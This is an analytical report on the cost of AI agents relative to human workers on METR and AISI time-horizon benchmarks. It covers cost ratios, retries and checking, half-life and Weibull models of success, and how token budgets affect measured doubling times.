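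The trend did not change when Redwood selected tasks from a narrower or wider range around the horizon. At the 80% horizon, ratios were still well below 1 with no upward trend, though o1-preview and o1 were notably more expensive. When Redwood included failed runs, the median rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are also expensive, but hardly changed for most other models.

Redwood found no sign that expensive successes on long tasks were raising the horizons while the typical cost stayed low. Among successful runs, the cost ratio fell as tasks got longer. The affordable horizon Redwood calculated also rose rapidly under strict limits on the ratio.

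AISI's power law gives a similar result. If tokens grow as human time to the power k, and the price per token is constant, the cost ratio is proportional to human time to the power k − 1. With k between 0.7 and 1.0, the ratio stays flat or falls as tasks get longer. At k = 0.85, a task ten times as long would have a cost ratio about 30% lower. This evidence is only partly independent, because AISI also used METR's tasks and looked only at successful runs.

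### Why the two analyses disagree

Ord divides an agent's budget, the most it may spend on any one task, by its horizon. Redwood instead uses what agents actually spent on tasks close to their horizon.

The budget has to be much larger than typical spending because a horizon depends partly on successes on much longer tasks. An agent with a two-hour horizon and β = 1 completes one in five eight-hour tasks. If the budget is too small for those successes, they count as failures and the fitted horizon drops. Suppose the agent costs $1 per human hour on tasks of every length. It then needs a budget of $8 to complete an eight-hour task. Dividing that budget by the two-hour horizon gives $4 per human hour, four times the true cost.

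Differences between runs add to the gap. In a preprint by Bai and colleagues on eight frontier models doing software tasks, token use varied by up to 30 times from run to run, according to DoiT, a company that helps businesses manage cloud spending. A budget has to cover the expensive runs, even if most cost far less.

For GPT-5, Redwood found that successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. Reaching a horizon in that range took a budget of more than $10 per task. To see what the money bought, Redwood raised the spending limit step by step and noted which new successes moved the horizon. Below $1, they were mostly on tasks of under 16 minutes. Above $10, they were mostly on tasks of 4 to 16 hours, and these lifted the horizon from about 2 hours toward 3.5. (The horizon is longer than METR's original 2 hours 17 minutes because Redwood used METR's revised data.)

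The choice of method, however, explains only part of the disagreement about GPT-5. Ord's $120 an hour implies a budget of $240 for a two-hour horizon, whereas Redwood's data give about the same horizon for roughly $10, or $5 an hour. That difference of about 24 times is in the budget itself, so it must come from the inputs. The main cause seems to be the use of o1's prices for GPT-5, along with METR's revisions. Switching from the budget to typical spending lowers the hourly cost by a further factor of about six, from $5 to about $0.86, assuming a typical task takes 1.5 hours.

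Using its own prices, Redwood calculated that a method like Ord's would give between $5 and $59 an hour across models, less than half the $120 an hour for a person. These figures were still 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful runs near the horizon. Ord's upward trend would remain if the overstatement were the same for every model, but it varies sevenfold between models, so the method could produce a trend where there is none or hide a real one. Redwood suspects that the cheapest points have a similar problem, though perhaps a smaller one.

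Someone using an agent also pays for failed runs, which may continue until the budget is gone. Including those runs doesn't justify the higher estimate for GPT-5. Suppose it attempts 1.5-hour tasks with a limit of $10 and succeeds half the time. Even if it spends the full $10 on every run, each success costs $20, which is 11% of the $180 a person would cost.

Redwood gives the better estimate of what agents cost on METR's tasks. Ord's saturation point is instead the spending limit an evaluator must set to see nearly all of a model's horizon.

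### How far the 3% can be trusted

Redwood's figure comes from tasks that agents completed, which may be unusually cheap. For example, an agent might complete half of all two-hour tasks at 3% of human pay and give up on the other half, which would cost 150%. The median success would then cost 3%, but the average task would cost more than 75%. Redwood thinks this kind of selection probably explains why the ratio falls on longer tasks, where agents succeed less often.

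The check at the 80% horizon limits the problem, since agents complete most tasks of that length and the cost ratios are still low. Selection matters for a company that wants to hand over all its two-hour tasks, because it can't assume that they will cost 3% of what people cost. It matters much less for explaining why METR's horizons rose. Those horizons rise only when agents complete more tasks, so if the completed tasks were cheap, heavy spending can't have raised them.

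The assumed prices probably make agents look too expensive. An agent rereads its transcript at every step, so most of its tokens should be input, which is cheaper than output. Bai and colleagues found that input tokens made up most of the bill, according to DoiT. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenRouter charged $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, which Redwood averaged to $18. Anthropic charged half as much, $3 and $15. If input accounts for at least half the bill at Anthropic's prices, then at least five-sixths of the tokens are input, and the average price is $5 or less. Redwood's estimate would then be at least 3.6 times too high.

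Redwood checked its estimates against the exact costs METR had recorded for a few tasks and found them reasonably close, so the typical error may be smaller than this. The error could also affect the trend. As agents take on longer tasks, they reread longer transcripts, which probably raises the share of input tokens. If so, the true cost ratio would have fallen over time while Redwood's estimate stayed flat.

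Differences between scaffolds also affect token use and are harder to correct for. Redwood argues that they would have to change costs many times over to affect its conclusion. This is convincing for the ratio itself, which would have to rise 33-fold to reach cost parity, but less so for the trend, because even a twofold change in overhead between older and newer models could hide a modest rise in the ratio.

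These cost estimates could also be too high or too low for two other reasons. METR's agents had no instruction to save money and might have been able to complete some tasks for less. Developers may also have trained their models on work that resembles the benchmarks, which would make METR's tasks cheaper for agents than unfamiliar work of the same length. Redwood sees no reason why such training should affect longer tasks more than shorter ones, so it doubts that the trend would change.

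The choice of human baseline may matter more than any of these. METR times people who are new to each task, and in its small comparison these newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If that gap applied generally, and maintainers cost the same per hour, an agent that costs 3% as much as a newcomer would cost 15% to 54% as much as a maintainer. A company replacing experienced staff would then save 46% to 85% of their cost, rather than 97%.

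The ratio also leaves out the time people spend explaining the task and checking the result. If a person paid $120 an hour would take two hours to do a task, an agent at 3% of that cost would do it for $7.20. Paying someone at the same rate to check the work for twelve minutes would cost $24, more than three times as much as the agent.

A ratio measured on tasks of minutes to hours also may not hold for tasks of days or weeks. Both analyses came out before METR's November 2026 update, which included much longer tasks. If the ratio stayed at 3%, an agent would complete a 27-hour task for about $120, compared with $4,050 for a person at METR's rate of $150 an hour.

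The largest MirrorCode run, which used a billion tokens, suggests that agents could cost more relative to people on very long software projects. If the same work would take an engineer four 40-hour weeks at $120 an hour, the engineer would cost $19,200. At $5 per million tokens, the agent would cost $5,000, or 26% as much. But AISI paid less than $60 for its most expensive cyber run. If that run used all 50 million tokens allowed, the price was at most $1.20 per million, and at that price the MirrorCode run would cost about 6% as much as the engineer. Both figures are above 3%, but in either case the agent would cost much less than the engineer.

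### Spending closer to human cost

Agents reached their measured horizons at a small fraction of what people would cost, so Redwood argues that companies could spend much more per task and still save money. Any improvement from the extra spending would be in addition to METR's trend.

In April 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimated time horizons for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. It put public models' 50% horizon on these tasks at somewhere between a month and several years as of March 1, if the agent's budget for tokens and experiments matches what a person would cost. The estimate is based on demonstrations, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. The horizon at 90% reliability would be much shorter.

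Spending is only part of the reason for such long horizons. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, which Redwood published the same month, agents doing months of easily checked work need a somewhat custom scaffold as well as large amounts of inference. Even so, they cost much less than people would for the same work. On METR's older suite, which includes less favorable tasks, the essay put the 80% horizon of the best public models at a little over an hour.

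## What retries and parallel attempts add, and what they cost

If each attempt costs 3% of what a person would charge, a company can make 33 attempts before the agent costs as much as the person. How much those attempts help depends on whether an agent that fails a task once will fail it again, and on how much it costs to check which attempts succeeded.

The company can spend the money in series, extending a single run so that the agent can revise its answer and submit again, or in parallel, starting several separate runs and keeping the best result. A long run can build on what the agent has already found out, but an early mistake may mislead the agent for the rest of the run. Separate runs avoid that problem but repeat the groundwork each time. A retry from scratch after a failed run has the same chance of success as a parallel run, and the company can stop paying at the first success.

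### The k-attempts formula

If an agent completes a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 50%, four attempts give 94%.

The formula is correct for a single task with a known p. It misleads when p is an average over many tasks, as the 50% in a time horizon is. Near GPT-5's horizon, about a third of tasks always succeeded, a third always failed and a third varied. Suppose the tasks that varied succeed half the time. Four attempts then give:

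(1/3 × 100%) + (1/3 × 94%) + (1/3 × 0%) ≈ 65%

Four attempts raise success from 50% to 65%, and no number of further attempts can raise it above 67%. (That ceiling is a little too strict. A task with a 10% chance of success fails six times in a row more than half the time, so some tasks that seem impossible would eventually succeed.)

The same pattern appears across METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent and success depended only on the task's length, an AI system's runs on the same task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. They did so in 83%. Tasks that take people equally long evidently differ a lot in how hard they are for AI systems, and retrying doesn't remove that difference.

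### Who picks the right answer

In the 65% figure, a task counts as complete if any of the four attempts succeeded. To use the result, the company has to know which attempt succeeded.

An automatic test is the cheapest way to check whether an attempt succeeded. Running a test suite or checking a formal proof costs almost nothing, but tests let some bad work through. METR found that agents do substantially worse when reviewers judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

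Retrying makes a faulty test more of a problem. Suppose a test passes every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, and the company retries until something passes. The share of accepted answers that are correct is:

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × 10%)

The share of accepted work that is correct would be 91% if the agent succeeds half the time, but only 34% if it succeeds one time in twenty. On hard tasks, most of the work the company accepts would therefore be wrong.

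Results fell on most benchmarks when McFadyen and colleagues scored the answer a user would more likely have received, such as the last one, instead of the best answer in each run. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. In a small pilot, having the model pick the best of its own answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives some reason for caution about relying on models to choose among their own attempts. Recent models' stated confidence matches their average accuracy better than earlier models' did, but their ability to tell which tasks they will solve has not clearly improved. Choosing among attempts at one task is a somewhat different problem, though it also requires a model to recognize its own failures.

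Otherwise a person has to check each attempt. If each check costs 10% of what that person would charge to do the whole task, as when checking a two-hour task takes twelve minutes, ten checks cost as much as paying the person to do it.

### Resubmission, feedback and parallel runs by benchmark

McFadyen and colleagues measured what retries add when checking is perfect. They compared runs with feedback on each answer to runs without it, and compared one long run to ten shorter runs that split the same number of tokens. The first two columns of figures below show the gain in percentage points from the first submission to the best result. The last two show success rates at the full token budget.

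| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | One long run | Ten short runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |

Resubmission helped on every benchmark. Feedback on whether each answer was right significantly improved final success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, and the effect was much larger on Humanity's Last Exam. Models kept improving there for 12 or 13 submissions, most of them short answers. With this feedback, a model can keep proposing answers until one works, but someone with a hard question and no answer key can't provide it. McFadyen and colleagues consider it most realistic where a checker already exists, as with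 running code or verifying a formal proof.

On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, three or four submissions gave 90% of the gain from repeated submissions. Models usually stopped producing new answers before they used up their tokens. The scaffold stopped a run after three equivalent answers in a row. Without feedback, this rule ended at least 92% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where about a third of runs used up their tokens instead.

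Ten short runs beat one long run on average, but the gain was large only on the two benchmarks made up of questions that models answer without tools. The HealthBench result may overstate the gain because, for this comparison, McFadyen and colleagues counted any answer scoring above the median of 0.38 as a success. A slightly better answer could therefore turn a failure into a success.

On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs sharing the budget were already ahead of a single run at about 219,000 tokens. On the other three benchmarks, splitting the budget helped only near the top of the range. Ten runs overtook one at a total of 5 to 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. With smaller budgets, each of the ten runs had too few tokens to get far with a problem.

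Newer models gained less from parallel runs on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, although 12 problems are too few to rely on. For long software tasks, it therefore makes sense to give one run enough tokens before starting a second.

### Half-lives and cost parity

To estimate what retries cost on long tasks, one needs to know how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then halves with every fixed increase in task length, which Ord calls the agent's half-life:

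P(success) = 2^(−length ÷ half-life)

The half-life is the same as the 50% horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

We would expect this if a long task were a chain of steps and failing any step meant failing the task. It would also mean that agents seldom recover from their mistakes. Ord judged by eye that the curve, which has one parameter, fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. Ord's curve puts the 80% horizon at 32% of the 50% horizon. METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 25%, and the difference is within the margin of error.

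If attempts are independent, the expected number until the first success is 1 ÷ P(success), so the cost ratio with free checking is:

cost ratio = cost of one attempt × 2^(length ÷ half-life)

When each attempt costs 3% of what a person would charge, the ratio reaches 1 at log2(1 ÷ 0.03), or about 5.1 half-lives. The best public models of November 2026 have a horizon of 27 hours, so they reach that point on a task of about 137 hours, somewhat less than a working month.

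Halving the price of inference adds only one half-life, or 27 hours, to the limit, whereas doubling the agent's half-life doubles the limit. If a person checks every attempt for 10% of the cost of the task, the limit falls sharply, to 2.9 half-lives, or 79 hours. Even with free inference, it would be only 3.3 half-lives.

These limits assume that all tasks of a given length are equally hard. If the AI can never complete some tasks, the expected number of attempts is infinite, and the company needs a rule for giving up. The table below shows the cost per extra success for tasks at the horizon, using the split into thirds from above. Each row covers tasks on which all earlier attempts failed. The cost per extra success is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success, as a share of what a person would charge.

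| Attempt | Chance of success | Cost per extra success, free checking | Cost per extra success, checking at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 50% | 6% | 26% |
| 2nd | 17% | 18% | 78% |
| 3rd | 10% | 30% | 130% |
| 4th | 5.6% | 54% | 234% |
| 5th | 2.9% | 102% | 442% |

With free checking, the company should give the task to a person after four failures. With paid checking, it should do so after two. If attempts were independent, every row would look like the first, and the company would have no reason to stop. The chance of success falls because each failure makes it likelier that the task is one the agent can't do. (The 3% is also a median for successful runs, and failed runs can cost more.)

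### A failure rate that falls

The half-life model may be too pessimistic about long tasks. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive. It adds a parameter, κ, that lets the failure rate change as the task goes on:

P(success) = 2^(−(length ÷ horizon)^κ)

If κ = 1, this is the half-life model. If κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the agent gets further into a task. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had lower failure rates overall, but their κ was no lower.

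In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded from this result that the failure rate was probably not constant. A Weibull curve with κ below 1 predicts higher success than the half-life model on tasks longer than the horizon and lower success on shorter ones. At eight times the horizon, for example, the half-life model predicts a success rate of 0.4%, while a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 predicts 9%.

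The next table shows the task length, in multiples of the horizon, at which retries cost as much as a human. It again assumes that each attempt costs 3% of the human cost and that all tasks of the same length are equally hard.

| Checking cost per attempt | κ = 1 (half-life) | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | 5.1 | 6.1 | 14.9 |
| 10% of human cost | 2.9 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 20% of human cost | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

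With a 27-hour horizon and free checking, the limit is 137 hours under the half-life model and about 400 hours if κ = 0.6. If checking costs 20%, the range narrows to 57–94 hours. The choice of curve therefore matters most when checking can be automated.

METR's data do not show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's logistic curve fitted better for another seven. The curves nearly coincide at moderate success rates and differ at the extremes, where there are few data. Ord points out that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's.

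*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared exponential decay, as in the half-life model, with METR's logistic curve on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. This comparison didn't distinguish between them either, since both ranked AI models similarly and gave time horizons of the same order of magnitude.

### What repeated runs add

A more basic problem with reading κ from these curves is that the fitted κ can be below 1 even if the failure rate never falls during any task. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate, but the rate is high for some tasks and low for others. Almost all the successes on long tasks then come from those with low failure rates, so average success falls more slowly than the half-life model predicts, which gives a κ below 1. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

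Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that we can't tell from the curves which of the two explanations is right. A logistic curve like METR's with β no greater than 1 could come either from tasks with constant failure rates or from tasks on which the rate rises. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant failure rate, but with different rates for different tasks, the fitted κ was 0.53.

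Running the same task more than once can help, because it shows how far the runs agree. In Zhao's model, with κ now describing a single task:

chance that r runs all succeed = chance that one run succeeds on a task r^(1/κ) times as long

If κ = 1, two runs both succeed on one-hour tasks as often as a single run succeeds on two-hour tasks. If the two runs both succeed more often than that, κ is above 1.

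In METR's data, the failure rate usually appears to rise during a task, which corresponds to a κ above 1. For the leading models, the median estimate of 1/κ was about 0.52 in the newer release of the data and 0.39 in the older one, so κ was about 2 or more. None of Zhao's confidence intervals for κ fell entirely below 1. In the older data, the intervals for all five leading models ruled out a constant or falling failure rate. In the newer data, nine of ten intervals ruled it out in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on.

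Little evidence therefore remains for a falling failure rate, and the evidence for a rising one is suggestive. Zhao's estimates assume that runs of the same task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't change with length, and neither assumption can be verified from the data. A κ above 1 also doesn't prove that mistakes pile up during a task, because tasks may get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

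The value of retries depends more on how much runs agree than on why they agree. The chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^4, which expands to 4p − 6p² + 4p³ − p⁴, and Zhao's relation gives the average of each power of p. With 1/κ = 0.5 and β = 1, four attempts raise success at the horizon from 50% to 65%, the same as with the split into thirds. On tasks four times as long as the horizon, they raise it from 20% to 29%, whereas independent attempts would raise it to 59%.

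On the same assumptions, four attempts lengthen the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.7, and ten attempts by about 2.1. The four-attempt figure implies a budget elasticity of 0.4. If κ is 1, which the results on tasks with timed people do not rule out, four attempts lengthen the horizon by a factor of 2.7. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, four attempts therefore lengthen the horizon as much as three to five months of progress in the models would, provided that checking is perfect and uses none of the budget.

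## How the budget rule changes the measured doubling time

The token limit can change the doubling time as well as the horizon. On AISI's cyber tasks, raising the limit made the doubling time much shorter. But on METR's software tasks, Redwood Research capped spending at a small share of human cost and found that the doubling time hardly changed. The budget rule explains part of this difference, because a token limit is the same for every task, while a cap set as a share of human cost is higher for longer tasks.

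### Cyber trends at two token limits

In July 2026, AISI compared trends in the 80% time horizon on its short cyber tasks at limits of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task. For models released over the previous year, the trend among the best models was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. Their horizon was roughly 14 hours at that limit, compared with 2 hours at 2.5 million.

A trend that is 60% steeper has 1.6 times as many doublings in the same period, so its doubling time is about 38% shorter. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 67 to 91 days with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 40 to 50 days with 50 million. These figures only roughly agree with AISI's 60%. A 60% steeper trend would shorten the range of 67 to 91 days to 42 to 57 days, and the midpoints of the published ranges,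 79 and 45 days, imply a trend 76% steeper.

AISI's 60% fits the horizons better, so the calculations below use doubling times of 79 and 49 days, which differ by a factor of 1.6. The two horizons differ by a factor of 7, or 2.8 doublings. With these doubling times, the trend lines move apart by 2.8 doublings in a year, so the horizons would have been about equal a year ago. With 79 and 45 days, they would have been equal only ten months ago, and before that the larger limit would have given the shorter horizon, which makes no sense.

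AISI's earlier *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a doubling time of 4.7 months, or about 143 days, also at 2.5 million tokens. That estimate covered late 2024 to February 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both did much better than the trend predicted. The fall from 143 days to 79 therefore reflects newer models and a shorter period. Only the further fall to 49 days comes from the budget, so comparing 49 days with 143 would overstate the budget's effect.

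The budget still matters a great deal for an extrapolated date. The table extends the cyber trends to tasks of one working month.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Months until 167 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 79 days | 16.6 |
| 14 hours | 79 days | 9.3 |
| 14 hours | 49 days | 5.8 |

Raising the limit brings the date forward by almost 11 months. About seven of those come from the longer starting horizon and three and a half from the steeper trend. Month-long tasks may need more than 50 million tokens, in which case the trend at that limit would flatten before reaching them. By comparison, uncertainty in the human task times changed METR's doubling time by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's analysis.

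The 14-hour figure is uncertain. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those six. AISI had also reported that, without the 2.5-million limit, success rates were too high for it to calculate horizons. For the July comparison it used a penalized logistic fit, which discourages extreme parameter values. Such a fit produces a finite horizon even when a model solves nearly everything, but that horizon depends partly on the strength of the penalty. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its own regularization penalty that had affected its measurements.

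The 2-hour figure has problems too. Mythos Preview completed all six of the long tasks on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 always completed five of them, and it always completed the sixth once AISI removed the limit. A logistic curve can still give such models a short 80% horizon if they fail some shorter tasks, but then the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of whether the models will complete it. The models also needed fewer tokens than the earlier power-law example assumed, which was about 8 million for a 12-hour task.

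The direction of AISI's result is therefore more reliable than its size. A higher budget limit makes the trend steeper only if newer models gain more from it than older ones, and newer models did gain more from large budgets on most of the benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues tested.

### The budget elasticity and the slope

AISI's two horizons give an estimate of the budget elasticity, written α here:

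α = ln(14 ÷ 2) ÷ ln(50 ÷ 2.5) = ln 7 ÷ ln 20 ≈ 0.65

At this elasticity, doubling the token limit lengthens the horizon by a factor of 2^0.65, or about 1.6.

Another set of cyber tests gives a similar but somewhat higher elasticity of about 0.76. Lyptus Research measured a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, so five times the tokens gave 3.4 times the horizon. The higher value makes sense because these budgets are smaller, and a tight limit should matter more.

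To see how the elasticity affects a trend, write the horizon as:

ln H = a + g·t + α(t)·ln B

Here H is the horizon, t is the model's release date, and B is the token limit as a multiple of 2.5 million. The constant a sets the starting level, g is the growth rate at 2.5 million tokens, and α(t) is the elasticity for models released at time t. If B stays fixed, the slope of the trend is:

slope = g + (yearly rise in α) · ln B

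If α is the same for old and new models, the last term is zero and the limit doesn't affect the doubling time. The slope changes only if newer models gain more from extra budget than older ones did.

AISI's figures imply a fast rise in α. A doubling time of 79 days corresponds to g = 3.2 per year, and 60% of that is 1.9. Dividing 1.9 by ln 20 gives a yearly rise of about 0.64, so α would have risen from nearly zero to 0.65 in a year. The true starting value was probably higher, because AISI's older models also did better with more tokens.

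That rise can't continue for long. If the tokens a task needs grow as human time to the power 0.85, α can't exceed about 1.2, and at this pace it would reach that limit in ten months. By then only the token budget would limit the horizon, whether the budget was 2.5 million or 50 million tokens. Both trends would have the same slope, and horizons would grow only as models learned to complete tasks with fewer tokens. The 60% is probably specific to a period when 2.5 million tokens had become too few for the best models but 50 million were still enough for most tasks.

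α may rise because models get better at using a long run, for example by recovering from mistakes. It may also rise because their horizons have grown so much that a limit that used to be high enough now cuts off tasks they could complete. The equation doesn't distinguish between these causes.

McFadyen and colleagues give some evidence on where the gains come from. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two independent runs solved it, and measured reliability as the share of runs that solved such a task. Newer models reached more tasks, and they also became more reliable on every benchmark in this analysis except HealthBench. On the short cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, both improvements were largest on harder tasks. Newer models also began to succeed at smaller budgets, and from that point their scores usually rose faster as they used more tokens.

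AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Newer models also gained less from parallel runs than older ones, so an evaluator who used the extra budget for parallel runs might see a smaller increase in the slope, or even a decrease.

### Budgets that grow over time

An evaluator may also raise the limit from one generation of models to the next. If α is constant, the slope becomes:

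slope = g + α · (growth rate of the budget)

Part of the measured trend then comes from larger budgets, and that part will disappear when budgets stop growing. *METR Time Horizons* argues that if Ord is right that inference scaling was the main driver of the speed-up since 2024, progress should soon return to its earlier rate. Even so, after two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven, horizons would be about ten times as long as at the slower rate.

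Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 adds about 1.6 doublings of the time horizon a year. According to the equation, if α is 0.65, budgets would have to grow 5.6-fold every year to produce that. METR's token limit rose 16-fold in late 2025, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained little from most of the increase. On a plateau, where α is close to zero, no realistic budget growth would be enough.

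Tests at a fixed budget also show large gains from better models. AISI gave successive models 10 million tokens each for a simulated attack on a corporate network. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by at most 59%. Eighteen months of model progress therefore improved results much more than a tenfold increase in budget, although steps completed are not the same as a time horizon.

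### Redwood's affordable horizon

Redwood Research tested more directly whether METR's trend depends on heavier spending. It estimated how fast horizons would have grown if AI spending had been capped at a fixed share of the cost of human labor.

For each model, Redwood fitted one logistic curve to the chance of success on tasks of different lengths. It fitted another to the chance that a successful run had stayed under the chosen cost ratio. Multiplying them gives the chance of a success that is also affordable:

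P(success and affordable) = P(success) × P(affordable, given success)

The affordable horizon is the longest task length at which the probability of success, multiplied by the probability that a successful run is affordable, is at least 50%. Redwood needed a separate curve for each probability because the first falls as tasks get longer while the second rises, and a single logistic curve can only rise or only fall.

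Without a budget limit, a model might have a two-hour horizon with β = 1. If 80% of its successes fit within the budget at every task length, its horizon under the budget is 72 minutes. At that length it succeeds 62.5% of the time without the limit, and 80% of 62.5% is 50%. If only half its successes fit, it would have to succeed every time to reach 50%, and if fewer than half fit, it would have no horizon under the budget.

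Redwood calculated the trend after 2024 with no cap and with caps of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32 of human cost. The doubling times were all between 3.0 and 3.3 months, or between 2.8 and 3.1 months for the 80% horizon. The cap changed the slope by at most about 10%, compared with 60% for AISI's token limits. If companies had needed to spend a growing share of human cost to keep up with METR's trend, the trend should have been considerably slower under the strictest cap.

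The trends don't all include the same models, which weakens the comparison of their slopes. A strict cap removes models whose successes were too expensive, and the remaining models might show steady progress even if costs were rising among the excluded models. Enough recent models stayed under the tightest cap for Redwood to fit a trend, so low-cost progress did continue. Using the same models at every cap would still give a cleaner comparison.

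### Fixed tokens against a fixed share

If tokens cost $2 per million and a person costs $150 an hour, AISI's lower limit of 2.5 million tokens costs $5. That is 1.7% of the $300 a person would charge for a two-hour task, but only 0.24% of the $2,100 for a 14-hour task. A company willing to pay 1.7% of the human cost for either task would pay $35 for the 14-hour one.

The next table compares AISI's limits with Redwood's tightest cap at these prices.

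| Task length | Cost of 2.5 million tokens, as share of human cost | Cost of 50 million tokens, as share of human cost | Tokens allowed at 1/32 of human cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 13% | 267% | 0.6 million |
| 2 hours | 1.7% | 33% | 4.7 million |
| 14 hours | 0.24% | 4.8% | 33 million |
| 167 hours | 0.02% | 0.4% | 391 million |

Redwood's cap allows more tokens than AISI's lower limit on any task longer than about an hour, and more than 50 million tokens on tasks longer than about 21 hours.

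A fixed share may become slightly more generous as tasks get longer, since the tokens needed seem to grow no faster than human time. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* adds evidence for this. For most models, the tokens used per correct answer grew less than proportionally to the time the fastest people took. This result covers only puzzles that the model already solved fairly reliably.

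The choice of rule doesn't explain everything, however. Under a fixed share, the budget for a task at the horizon is proportional to H. Putting that into the equation, with α constant and below 1, gives:

ln H = (constant + g·t + α · ln share) ÷ (1 − α)

The share affects the trend's level but not its slope, which matches Redwood's nearly equal doubling times. But with α at 0.65, tightening the cap from 1/4 to 1/32 would shorten horizons by a factor of 8^(0.65 ÷ 0.35), or almost 50. Redwood found only a modest reduction for Claude Opus 4, the model it used to illustrate the method. The elasticity at these caps must therefore be far lower on METR's tasks than on AISI's cyber tasks. This agrees with METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 hardly improved when its budget rose from 8 million to 32 million tokens.

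Cyber tasks may have a higher elasticity because an agent can keep trying different attacks and see immediately whether one has worked. But the two analyses also used different models, and AISI's July comparison included some released after Redwood's analysis. Even at 2.5 million tokens, AISI's doubling time of 79 days (2.6 months) was shorter than any of Redwood's for the 50% horizon. AISI also used a penalty in its fitting method, while Redwood used a product of two curves.

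The success rate probably matters less. AISI used 80% and Redwood mainly 50%, but METR reported very similar trends at both levels, as did AISI in November 2025.

Applying both rules to the same runs would show how much of the difference comes from the rule. METR's public data would be enough to do this without new runs. If a 2.5-million limit slowed the software trend while a cap of 1/32 did not, the rule would be responsible. If neither slowed it, the difference would have to come from the tasks or the models.

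McFadyen and colleagues recommend tracking progress by comparing models at the same budgets across a wide range. Forecasting when automation will be affordable instead requires setting the budget at a fixed share of the cost of human labor.

### Spending up to cost parity

The most important missing measurement is the time horizon of agents allowed to spend as much as a person would cost. Redwood's trend with no cap doesn't provide it, because it includes only what METR's agents happened to spend, typically about 3% of human cost for current frontier models.

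If α stayed at 0.65 over that whole range, 33 times the budget would lengthen the horizon almost tenfold, or about a year of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. If α were 0.1, the horizon would grow by a factor of only 1.4, or less than two months of progress. Both values are plausible for some tasks, so the benefit of spending up to parity is very uncertain.

Some evidence suggests that returns fall at large budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rated solutions on the Elo scale, where a 400-point advantage means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Taking the best of several independent attempts gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten times as many attempts has 10-to-1 odds of beating the best of the original number.

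The agents' solutions kept improving up to 100 million tokens. But the gain per tenfold increase in tokens peaked and then declined, and at the largest budgets it was below 400 Elo points for every system when the benchmarks were pooled. So beyond a certain length, starting a fresh run was a better use of tokens than extending the old one. Elo points don't convert directly into hours of human work, but the decline is a reason not to assume that an elasticity measured between 2.5 and 50 million tokens will hold up to cost parity.

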